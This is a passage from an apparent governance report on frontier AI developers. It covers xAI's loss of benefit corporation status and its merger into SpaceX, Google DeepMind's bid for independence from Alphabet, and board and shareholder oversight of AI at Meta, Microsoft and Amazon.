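The vote required to give up benefit corporation status looks like the strongest protection. Every class of shares votes, including those that normally cannot, and holders of slightly more than a third of any one class can block the change. The same vote applies to a merger that would end the status. Chapter 78B favours ordinary companies in one respect, since it lets shareholders who object make a company buy their shares at market value when it becomes a benefit corporation, but not when it stops being one.

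### The end of the status

xAI amended its articles again in May 2024 and ceased to be a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute. If the company followed the statute, at least two-thirds of every class approved. Musk could have carried the vote alone only if he held that much of each class. xAI also raised $6 billion that month, as a *New York Times* report cited by Fan and Nguyen records, but there is no public evidence that the new investors asked for the change.

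Outsiders are very unlikely to notice when a private company gives up benefit corporation status. The company must file the amendment with the state, where anyone can look it up, but Chapter 78B does not require an announcement, and a private company does not have to send out the public voting documents that a listed one would. The duty to publish a benefit report also ends with the status. If xAI's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report was due by the end of April 2024, at most a few weeks before that duty ended.

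Well-informed people missed the change for more than a year. In spring 2025, Fan and Nguyen still discussed xAI, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company whose unusual structure reflected concern about AI safety. In May, Fortune (2025) listed it among the AI companies organised as public benefit corporations.

### What xAI told the court

xAI made the same statement itself, in a lawsuit about another company's mission. It joined Musk's case against OpenAI in November 2024, six months after giving up its status, and described itself to the court as a "Nevada benefit corporation". The Future of Life Institute found that it last did so in May 2025. The truth came out that August, through CNBC and LASST, a legal advocacy group that works on AI safety.

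Lawyers may have copied an old description, and nothing public shows that they knew it was wrong. The mistake was convenient for xAI, though, because it made the company look like a developer that had kept the kind of promise it accused OpenAI of breaking. It probably had no effect on the result, which depended on how late Musk had sued.

At the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Piedmont Exedra reports that he also confirmed xAI had not released its latest models as open source. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI, Musk answered that he had formed one, OpenAI, and asked why he would create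 another.

Musk told the jury that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. The distinction is reasonable, because donors to a charity receive only its promise to pursue its purpose, whereas xAI's investors bought shares and could vote on what the company became. But it does not explain why xAI kept claiming a status it had given up.

### How much was the law and how much was Musk

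The episode weakens the case for protecting a mission by making the exit vote harder. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class, which is much tougher than Delaware's requirement, yet xAI met it within about 13 months. Such a vote can protect a mission only if enough shareholders in at least one class want to keep it. As far as anyone knows, xAI had no shareholder whose job was to defend its public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have that job at their companies, and a Nevada benefit corporation could add something similar.

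The secrecy is harder to blame on the statute. Nevada law allowed xAI to say nothing, but another owner could have announced and explained the change, and would have had good reason to correct the court filings. Musk also had a reason to keep quiet that most founders would not have had, since he was suing a competitor over its mission while his own company was giving up its own.

xAI is only one company and was a benefit corporation only briefly, so its case is weak evidence about the legal form. Anthropic and other Delaware PBCs have listed their shares, so a company can have public investors and keep the status. xAI is not known to have made any decision differently because it was a benefit corporation. When it gave up the status in May 2024, the public may have lost very little apart from an annual report and a few parties who might have sued.

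### Two mergers under one owner

On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Musk said the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's debts. SpaceX acquired the combined company, X.AI Holdings Corp., on February 2, 2026. Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal as Musk looks to unify AI* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, put SpaceX's value at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion, so xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined value.

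xAI shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. Some executives could take cash instead, at about $75.46 a share, according to domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*. That implies a price of roughly $527 per SpaceX share. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May, so an original xAI share became about 0.72 of a new SpaceX share, worth nearly $97 at the June offering price.

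SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of its prospectus, describes both mergers as transactions between companies under common control. Musk was on both sides of each. A higher price for xAI meant giving away more of SpaceX, which mattered a great deal to anyone who owned only SpaceX shares. Musk had large stakes in both companies, so he was much less exposed if the price was too high or too low.

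If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, a merger that ended that status would have needed approval from two-thirds of every class of shares. SpaceX could have avoided that vote by keeping xAI as a subsidiary that was still a benefit corporation. As the only shareholder, it could then have ended the status at any time. Until it did, people who together owned 5% of SpaceX could have sued over xAI's mission, whereas Delaware's statute would have given that right only to SpaceX as the parent.

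### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX priced its offering on June 11, 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives the terms as 555,555,555 Class A shares at $135 each, or $75 billion. When the sale closed, SpaceX (2026) confirmed that the underwriters had bought another 83 million shares, the most their option allowed.

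SpaceX is a Texas corporation with three classes of common stock. Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share, and Class B has ten. Class C has no votes, and SpaceX had issued none when it listed. After the offering, Musk had 82.3% of the votes and about 46% of the shares. Both figures include 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions.

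Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight or nine. Musk controls that vote, and his majority of all the votes lets him fill the remaining seats too. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from investors who objected that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed. According to the letter, he had 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, figures that apparently exclude the restricted shares.

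Class B shareholders can elect most of the board as long as a single Class B share exists, so Musk could sell most of his stock and still choose most of the directors. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the time of the offering. If they kept them all, Musk would need slightly more than that number, a little under 4% of the company, to control the class. He would lose his majority of the general vote well before his holding fell that low.

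Because Musk has more than half the votes, Nasdaq treats SpaceX as a "controlled company". This exempts it from having a majority of independent directors and from leaving nominations and executive pay to fully independent committees. SpaceX told investors it would use some of these exemptions.

### Limits on shareholder lawsuits

Texas changed its corporate law in 2025 to let listed companies restrict lawsuits by their shareholders, and SpaceX adopted the restrictions before it listed. A shareholder or group must own 3% of SpaceX's shares to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX put the value of that stake at about $53 billion, whereas an investor needs $2 million of stock to sue Anthropic's directors over their duty to balance. In the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and funds connected with SpaceX director Antonio Gracias have enough shares to qualify alone. A federal court has enforced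 a similar threshold at another Texas company.

A plaintiff who met the threshold would also have to prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Serious carelessness would not be enough. A Delaware court could still find a breach and order a remedy, even if the company's charter ruled out damages.

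SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the main fallback is arbitration in Houston. Shareholders give up jury trials and cannot bring class actions, so a person with a small loss must sue alone. SpaceX acknowledges that suing alone could cost more than the shareholder might recover. It also warns that some of the rules are untested, including its position that a state court can hear federal securities claims that Congress reserved for federal courts.

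Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote is also difficult. Except when nominating directors or raising some procedural matters, a shareholder must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit holders of 67% of the votes. A pension fund that wanted SpaceX to publish more about the safety of its AI models would probably have to ask Musk. The restrictions apply only to shareholders, so a state attorney general could still sue SpaceX under unfair competition or public nuisance law, as California's attorney general did to OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

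### The AI business today

The AI business is one of SpaceX's three reporting segments. It had revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the company's total. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that $1.6 billion of this came from cloud services agreements signed during the quarter. The segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) gives a net loss of $541 million for SpaceX as a whole, less than half that amount. The segment can draw on SpaceX's other businesses and on the proceeds of a $75 billion share sale, some of which SpaceX planned to spend on computing capacity for AI. An independent laboratory losing that much would have to keep persuading investors to fund it, and they could ask for conditions.

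The merger did not give SpaceX a legally binding public mission. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Elon Musk Aims to Build Space-Based AI Data* reports that Musk called the merger "the next book in SpaceX and xAI's mission", but a founder's announcement does not change directors' legal duties. SpaceX is an ordinary business corporation. Its directors would face almost no risk of a lawsuit if they delayed a dangerous model and about as little if they released it early, though Musk could replace them in either case.

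Musk can also do AI work outside SpaceX. Its charter allows him to own and run competing businesses, and the company gives up its claim to certain opportunities that come to him first. Musk also runs Tesla, which is working with SpaceX on two early projects, Macrohard and Terafab. SpaceX told investors that the companies had not yet settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property.

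## Google DeepMind: a wholly owned unit of Alphabet

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has been part of a listed group since 2014. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of it, pays for its research and decides how to use the results. DeepMind's founders sold the company on terms meant to keep its most powerful technology out of Google's sole control. They later spent years asking for a separate legal form, which Google refused.

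Because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, the laboratory lacks most of the features that complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures. It has no minority shareholders whom Alphabet must treat fairly, and no trust or charity holds special rights over it. Alphabet can set the laboratory's budget, replace its directors, merge it with another team or close it. The Future of Life Institute describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures at length, but describes Google DeepMind briefly as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

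### The terms of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, the company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. Hassabis did not have to sell, because he had cash in hand and a plan to fund research by making games. This gave him some bargaining power, which he used through much of 2013.

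The main result was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that DeepMind and Google signed in the year before the sale. An anonymous source told Hodson that it gives a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind creates it. Google could not take over the intellectual property alone. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer his detailed questions about the agreement.

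9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, a summary of Hodson's article, takes the agreement at face value, which is probably too generous. The contract had two independent parties before the sale, but afterwards Google owned one of them, DeepMind, and could choose the directors who would have to enforce it. Microsoft needed OpenAI's consent to change the AGI clause in their contract, whereas Google may have needed only its own subsidiary's consent to change this agreement. The agreement would be much stronger if it gave the founders a personal right to enforce it, but its public record doesn't show whether it does.

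No outside authority examined these promises. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that competition regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain did not intervene in the purchase. Whether merger rules apply often depends on a company's revenue, and AI start-ups can be very valuable while earning almost nothing. DeepMind's founders had no attorney general to back them and had to rely on the terms they had negotiated.

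DeepMind's health business was an early test of its independence. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient's condition got worse. Because the work required patient records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent outsiders. By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which took over Streams, and the review panel ended. DeepMind had assured patients that it would not link their data to Google's products. Moving the team did not break that promise, but it removed the outsiders who checked whether DeepMind kept it.

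### The bid for independence

According to press accounts, DeepMind's founders began campaigning for a new legal form in about 2015, when Google reorganised itself under Alphabet and some of its projects became separate companies beside it. Joining those companies would still have left DeepMind with a single owner, and the founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

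*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the talks in May 2021, after they had failed. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Other accounts mention a "global interest company" and a company limited by guarantee, the usual form for an English nonprofit.

| Form | Google's position | Who chooses the board | What directors must serve |
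|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary (the existing form) | Only shareholder | Google | The benefit of its one shareholder |
| Partial spin-out | One shareholder among several | Whoever has most of the votes | The benefit of all the shareholders |
| Company limited by guarantee | No shares; perhaps one member among several | The members | The purposes in the company's articles |

The members of a company limited by guarantee each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Its articles of association, the English counterpart of a charter, usually forbid it to pay profits to members. Google could have been a member of such a company but not its owner. Google would have needed a licence to use DeepMind's inventions, as Microsoft did to use OpenAI's, and the licence could have excluded AGI.

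A partial spin-out might have changed very little. With 51% of the votes, Google would still have picked the board, although the directors would have had to consider other shareholders. English law has no category called "global interest company". The phrase describes an aim, and its effect would have depended on who elected the directors and what the articles of association required of them.

Every version had a funding problem. Hodson reports that in 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff, billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million. A company limited by guarantee cannot sell shares to cover such losses. It would have needed a long-term commitment from Google or donors, and a funder who can stop paying has considerable influence over a company, regardless of its articles of association. OpenAI had faced much the same problem as a nonprofit.

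DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Google has not explained its reasons in any detail. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* suggests a commercial motive, as Google was covering large losses and wanted to earn something from the researchers it paid for. The founders were also in a much weaker position than in 2013, when they could refuse to sell. Once Google held the shares, only Google could give them up, and Alphabet's directors would have had to justify to their stockholders parting with one of the world's best AI laboratories.

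The founders' one remaining source of leverage was the loyalty of their staff. Hodson describes many employees as more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which wanted to keep them in London rather than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But there is no public sign that DeepMind's staff ever threatened to leave over its legal form, the way OpenAI's staff did over Sam Altman's dismissal.

According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, but DeepMind would not become independent. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one in the 2014 agreement or existed alongside it. If it replaced the earlier board, the people who might one day want to restrain Google had lost their majority to Google employees.

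On April 20, 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group that had developed inside Google. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, which gave him authority over far more of Google's research. But the unit builds the models behind Google's search engine and cloud business, so it is much less likely to be spun out than a research laboratory in London would be.

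### Section 172 and a single shareholder

The original British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists. Its immediate parent is another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*, and its ultimate owner is Alphabet. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, each director of DeepMind Technologies must act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole." In doing so, the director must have regard to other matters, including the long-term consequences of a decision, the company's employees, suppliers and customers, and the company's effect on the community and the environment.

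The list somewhat resembles the balancing duty of a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it is weaker because directors must consider these matters as part of serving the members, and DeepMind has only one member. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court explained that the law has traditionally treated a company's interests as those of its members as a whole, with an exception to protect creditors when the company is insolvent or, on some authorities, approaching insolvency. The parent of a solvent subsidiary therefore largely decides what counts as the subsidiary's success.

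Alphabet also controls enforcement of the directors' duty. Directors owe the duty to the company, so only the company, or a member acting on its behalf, can sue over a breach. Through the companies in between, Alphabet can dismiss a director by an ordinary vote and usually forgive a breach afterwards. An employee or member of the public who feared that DeepMind was about to release a dangerous model would have no claim under section 172.

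A DeepMind director who thought a release was dangerous could argue against it, vote against it or resign, but could not mislead fellow directors to delay it, however sure he was of the danger. *Re Spring Media Investments Limited* (2026) concerned a director who had acted alone and covertly because he genuinely believed it was best for the company. His lawyers argued that this belief protected him. According to *Directors' duties lessons from Saxon Woods v Costa*, a note on the case by the law firm TLT, the High Court found no breach of duty, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the director's appeal.

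The British directors may not have much to decide in any case. In *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, DeepMind's statement for 2024, they report that other Alphabet companies employ all of DeepMind's workforce. Managers send information about research collaborations and compliance to both Alphabet's board and the British directors. The statement describes DeepMind's mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and its business as providing research and development services to the rest of the group. One risk listed in DeepMind's *Strategic Report* for the same year is that the other Alphabet companies will fail to keep talented staff.

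English law allows a company to make its mission binding on its directors. If a company has purposes other than its members' benefit, section 172(2) requires directors to pursue those purposes instead. DeepMind could add the safe development of AI to its articles as such a purpose, but its owner could remove it at any time, because amending the articles requires 75% of the votes and Alphabet's companies hold all of them.

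### Alphabet's board and the founders' votes

Decisions about Google DeepMind rest with Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors have the usual duties to stockholders, including overseeing legal compliance. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. The classes are otherwise identical, and a Class B share converts to Class A when it is sold.

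Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes as of April 6. Together they held 52.7% of the votes but owned about 6% of the shares. Neither has a majority alone, so if they voted against each other, the other shareholders would decide the outcome.

Their joint majority is also fairly narrow. Every Class B share they sell loses nine of its ten votes, and if nothing else changed, they would fall below half of the total vote after selling a little over 9% of their Class B stock. By contrast, Anthropic's founders can give away most of their stock without losing control.

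Shareholders elect all ten of Alphabet's directors each year and can remove them with or without cause. Seven of the ten are independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the others are Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In October 2025 the board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee has full access to Alphabet's records and employees for its investigations. It has the same three members as the audit committee and met once in 2025. Unlike those of OpenAI's safety committee, its listed responsibilities do not include approving or halting an AI model.

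Some Alphabet shareholders want closer supervision. Proposals for the June 2026 meeting included ones on the board's oversight of AI and on giving every share one vote, according to Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks company boards. Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals, and they all failed. The proposal for equal votes won about 31% of the vote, which was nearly all the votes that insiders did not control.

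### The AI Principles and the safety councils

Google's best-known promises about AI are in a policy it wrote for itself. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's technology to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

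The principles had some influence while Google's managers supported them, but almost no legal force. Like "Don't Be Evil", they gave no customer or member of the public a right to sue. Google could face legal action for lying about whether it was following them, but it was free to change them openly.

On February 4, 2025, Google revised its AI Principles and removed the list of forbidden applications. The new version commits Google to human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the announcement, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google did not need the consent of its shareholders or any regulator to make the change. It also did not have to notify a US state first, whereas the OpenAI Foundation must do so before it agrees to a change of mission.

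The revision does not prove bad faith. The international situation had changed since 2018, and a rule that nobody can amend may become a bad one. But because Google could revise the principles, they could not protect anyone who disagreed with its new judgment. Mowshowitz reports in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) that Google then agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons, and that the researcher Alex Turner, who had tried to prevent this, resigned.

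Mowshowitz calls it a cautionary tale, because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that this sort of thing would not happen. Without the text of that condition, it is impossible to tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or concluded that it did not cover models built by the merged unit.

Google DeepMind also has two internal review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against the principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems. Alphabet's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, oversees responsible AI development and co-chairs Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Employees on these councils probably know much more about the models than Alphabet's directors do, but the councils get their authority from management, which can overrule them or change their membership. Google announced an outside advisory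 council in 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, following protests about some of its members.

### Does a rich parent protect research?

The argument for ownership by a large group is that it frees researchers from having to please investors. Hodson calls DeepMind's 2017 loss a pittance for Alphabet. In those years the laboratory built AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and neither had to make money. A delay should also cost Alphabet relatively little, because if Gemini were six months late, the company would still have its advertising revenue and a stake in Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI has no comparable business. Alphabet also has more to lose from an accident than a start-up whose assets would not cover the damages.

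Alphabet's commercial interests can put pressure on DeepMind. When ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, Google responded by merging its laboratories to "significantly accelerate" their progress. An independent DeepMind would have had no search business to defend and perhaps less reason to hurry. Alphabet's pay rules add to this pressure. The stock award it gave Pichai in March 2026 had a target value of about $385 million. More than three-quarters of that depends on Alphabet's shareholder returns or on the value of its Waymo and Wing businesses, and none of the performance conditions concerns AI safety.

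Alphabet can no longer fund all its spending with its own cash, either. Alphabet (2026) announced in June that it would raise $80 billion by selling stock, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives the final total as $90 billion. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) lists AI infrastructure and computing capacity among the uses of the money.

On balance, the protection was real while research was cheap and far from Google's products, and it has weakened as both changed. The laboratory is still protected from outside investors, who cannot tell Alphabet how to run it. Half of the ordinary shares in the June underwritten offering were Class C shares, which carry no votes. Berkshire Hathaway invested $10 billion and received about 0.1% of the votes.

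## Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: AI laboratories as corporate divisions

The main AI laboratories at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are corporate divisions, which are not legal persons. They have no charter, shares or directors, and nobody can sue them separately from the parent company. The parent's directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the parent and its shareholders, and nobody owes a duty to the laboratories or to any purpose they announce. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes a British company whose directors owe it legal duties, even though Alphabet can replace them.

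Because these laboratories are corporate divisions, a chief executive can create, split or close one with a memo. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it agrees to move its own headquarters, or that of OpenAI's for-profit company, out of the state.

### Who runs the laboratories

Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and appointed Alexandr Wang to lead it as chief AI officer. Wang, who reports to Zuckerberg, had run Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake for about $14.3 billion. In August Meta divided the laboratory into four groups, for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure, and in October it cut about 600 of the laboratory's jobs. Meta has since set up Meta Compute, a team for computing capacity, whose leaders include Dina Powell McCormick, until recently a member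 of Meta's board.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) does not list Wang among the company's seven executive officers, which affects who approves his pay. A committee of independent directors approves stock awards to executive officers. For other employees, any one member of a three-person subcommittee can approve an award, and two of the three are Meta's chief financial officer and chief legal officer.

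Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led Microsoft AI since March 2024 and reports to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. In November 2025 Suleyman formed a superintelligence team, weeks after a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone. In March 2026 Nadella put another executive in charge of the Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models.

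Amazon's AGI organisation makes the Nova models. Rohit Prasad ran it until December 2025, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, combined it with the chip design and quantum computing teams. Jassy put Peter DeSantis, a veteran of Amazon's cloud business, in charge of the combined group, reporting directly to Jassy, and Prasad left the company.

### Which directors oversee AI

Meta's board reorganised its committees in June 2025, the month Zuckerberg created the laboratory. A new audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which includes generative AI, cybersecurity and the safety of young users. A risk and strategy committee reviews plans for technology and new products, and met twice in the rest of the year. Neither committee is responsible for approving a model's release. The board's lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, said in a letter to shareholders that the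 full board followed the development of frontier models.

A compliance committee can be expected to ask whether a chatbot obeys the laws on privacy and children. The risk that an unreleased model could help someone attack a power grid is a compliance question only if a law covers it. Regulators can impose requirements on a board, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done with Meta on privacy. Its order requires members of Meta's audit and privacy committee to meet set standards of independence and expertise, and an outside assessor to review the company's privacy practices every two years. Meta reports no comparable order on AI safety.

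At Microsoft, the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees responsible AI. Amazon's nearest equivalent is its nominating and corporate governance committee, which oversees human rights issues and the company's effects on customers and communities.

*Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman will leave Microsoft's board in December. Shareholders will vote on Collison and the other nominees on December 8. Collison's brother Patrick, who runs the payments company Stripe with him, already sits on Meta's board.

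### One founder or many shareholders

Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes on April 1, 2026, but only about 13.5% of its shares. Nearly all his shares are Class B, with ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares have one. He can elect or remove every director. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board.

Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta is much safer than that of Google's founders. Meta's Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold. Based on the April figures, he could sell about 111 million of his 342 million Class B shares, nearly a third, before he held less than half the votes.

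If Class B shares lose their majority of the votes, Meta's charter and bylaws divide the directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would then elect only one group a year, so a hostile majority would normally need two annual meetings to win control of the board.

As a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, Meta is not required to have a mostly independent board. It has chosen to keep one and counts 11 of its 12 directors as independent, but they all need Zuckerberg's votes to be elected. In May 2026 John Elkann, who sits on the committee that nominates directors and sets executives' pay, was re-elected with 82.7% support. Without Zuckerberg's shares he would have had 44.6%, according to *Meta AGM Results* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026), a newsletter post that recalculated all the results. Elkann had missed more than a quarter of his board and committee meetings the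 year before.

Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. Amazon's founder and executive chair, Jeff Bezos, is its largest individual shareholder but holds far less than a majority. About 85% of the 7.43 billion eligible shares were voted at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting. In practice, a board like Microsoft's mostly chooses its own successors, because shareholders nearly always elect its nominees. Microsoft's board could dismiss Nadella over a dangerous model, and he would have no large block of votes to use against the directors.

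The boards of Microsoft and Amazon can check their chief executives in a way that Meta's cannot, though nothing obliges them to do so for public safety. Zuckerberg's control of Meta could also favour safety, since investors could not vote him out for holding back a dangerous model, but it leaves the public dependent on what he believes.

### What the Meta privacy suit had to show

Meta and Amazon are Delaware corporations, so their directors have the *Caremark* duty to oversee legal compliance. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts often look to Delaware's decisions but do not have to follow them.

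The best-known recent attempt to enforce this duty at an AI developer concerned Facebook's handling of personal data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Since 2012, an FTC order had restricted how Facebook shared such data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC a $5 billion penalty.

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several current and former directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The suit was derivative, meaning that the shareholders sued on the company's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. They sought more than $8 billion. Their oversight claim depended on showing that

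- Facebook had a specific legal obligation, the 2012 order;
- the directors knew that the company was breaking it, or deliberately ignored the signs;
- the company had lost money as a result.

The second point is usually the hardest to prove. These plaintiffs reached trial, which few do. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. The defendants had denied wrongdoing, and the court never decided whether they had failed in their duty.

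The settlement, announced that November, was for $190 million, none of which went to the users whose data Cambridge Analytica took. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, in a statement printed in Meta's proxy, calls it the second-largest derivative oversight settlement on record. The amount was a little over 2% of what the plaintiffs had sought and less than Meta's average daily operating income in 2025.

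One of the defendants, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, now sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee. Another, Reed Hastings, is a director of Anthropic.

### When an AI system harms other people

Suppose criminals use a Meta model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. The hospital and the patients' families might sue Meta for negligence. Meta's shareholders could not sue on their behalf. To recover money from the directors, shareholders would have to show that a breach of duty caused a loss to Meta itself.

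Unless Meta pays damages or its business suffers, there is no loss to recover. Even if Meta pays heavily, the directors are safe if they honestly considered the risk and accepted it. The Court of Chancery took this view in 2009, when Citigroup shareholders sued over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. It refused to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, as opposed to failing to monitor illegal conduct. Meta's shareholders would have a stronger case, closer to the privacy suit, if the directors had knowingly let staff skip tests that a statute required.

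Two other Delaware cases show that oversight claims can sometimes proceed after people outside the company die. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal outbreak of listeria. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim go ahead against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million. In both cases the plaintiffs alleged that the board had no proper system for learning about safety problems, the most important risk the company faced.

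A plaintiff could argue that AI safety is as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to a food maker or aircraft safety to an aircraft maker. This would be easier to argue against a company that does little besides AI than against Amazon, which also runs shops, warehouses and a cloud business. The comparison is also weakened because food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws, and both companies had suffered large losses. Meta's board has given a committee responsibility for generative AI, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that the board had no oversight system at all. The directors would not necessarily be liable even if the committee did its job badly.

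In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, including a duty to report serious warning signs upwards. If the head of an AI division counts as an officer and hides lawbreaking from the board, shareholders could have a claim against that person too. Investors can also sue a company that misled them about its AI risks, but they must show a false or misleading statement and a loss on their shares. In both kinds of claim, harm to the public matters only to the extent that it affects the company or its investors.

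### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders can also ask a company to do something, usually to publish a report. The proposals below all failed, and the boards could have refused them even if they had passed, because they were requests. The figures come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and *Form 8-K* (2026), and from Microsoft's published results of its December 2025 meeting (2025). Percentages exclude abstentions.

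| Meeting | Subject of the report requested | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, May 2025 | Use of data in AI | 493.9 | 4,481.0 | 9.9% | 31.9% |
| Meta, May 2025 | Deepfakes in child exploitation | 321.2 | 4,655.7 | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Use of data in AI | 503.7 | 4,446.9 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
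| Microsoft, December 2025 | Use of data in AI | 683.9 | 4,435.8 | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Human rights due diligence | 1,336.9 | 3,738.3 | 26.3% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 35.5 | 5,104.2 | 0.7% | – |

The last column subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from those against. For 2026 it uses the 3.419 billion votes in the proxy's ownership table, as *Meta AGM Results* does. For 2025 it subtracts all the Class B votes at the meeting, nearly all of which were his. Meta does not disclose how he voted, but the totals leave little doubt that he voted against. On the 2026 data proposal, for example, only 522 million votes were in favour or abstained, so the great majority of his votes must have been against.

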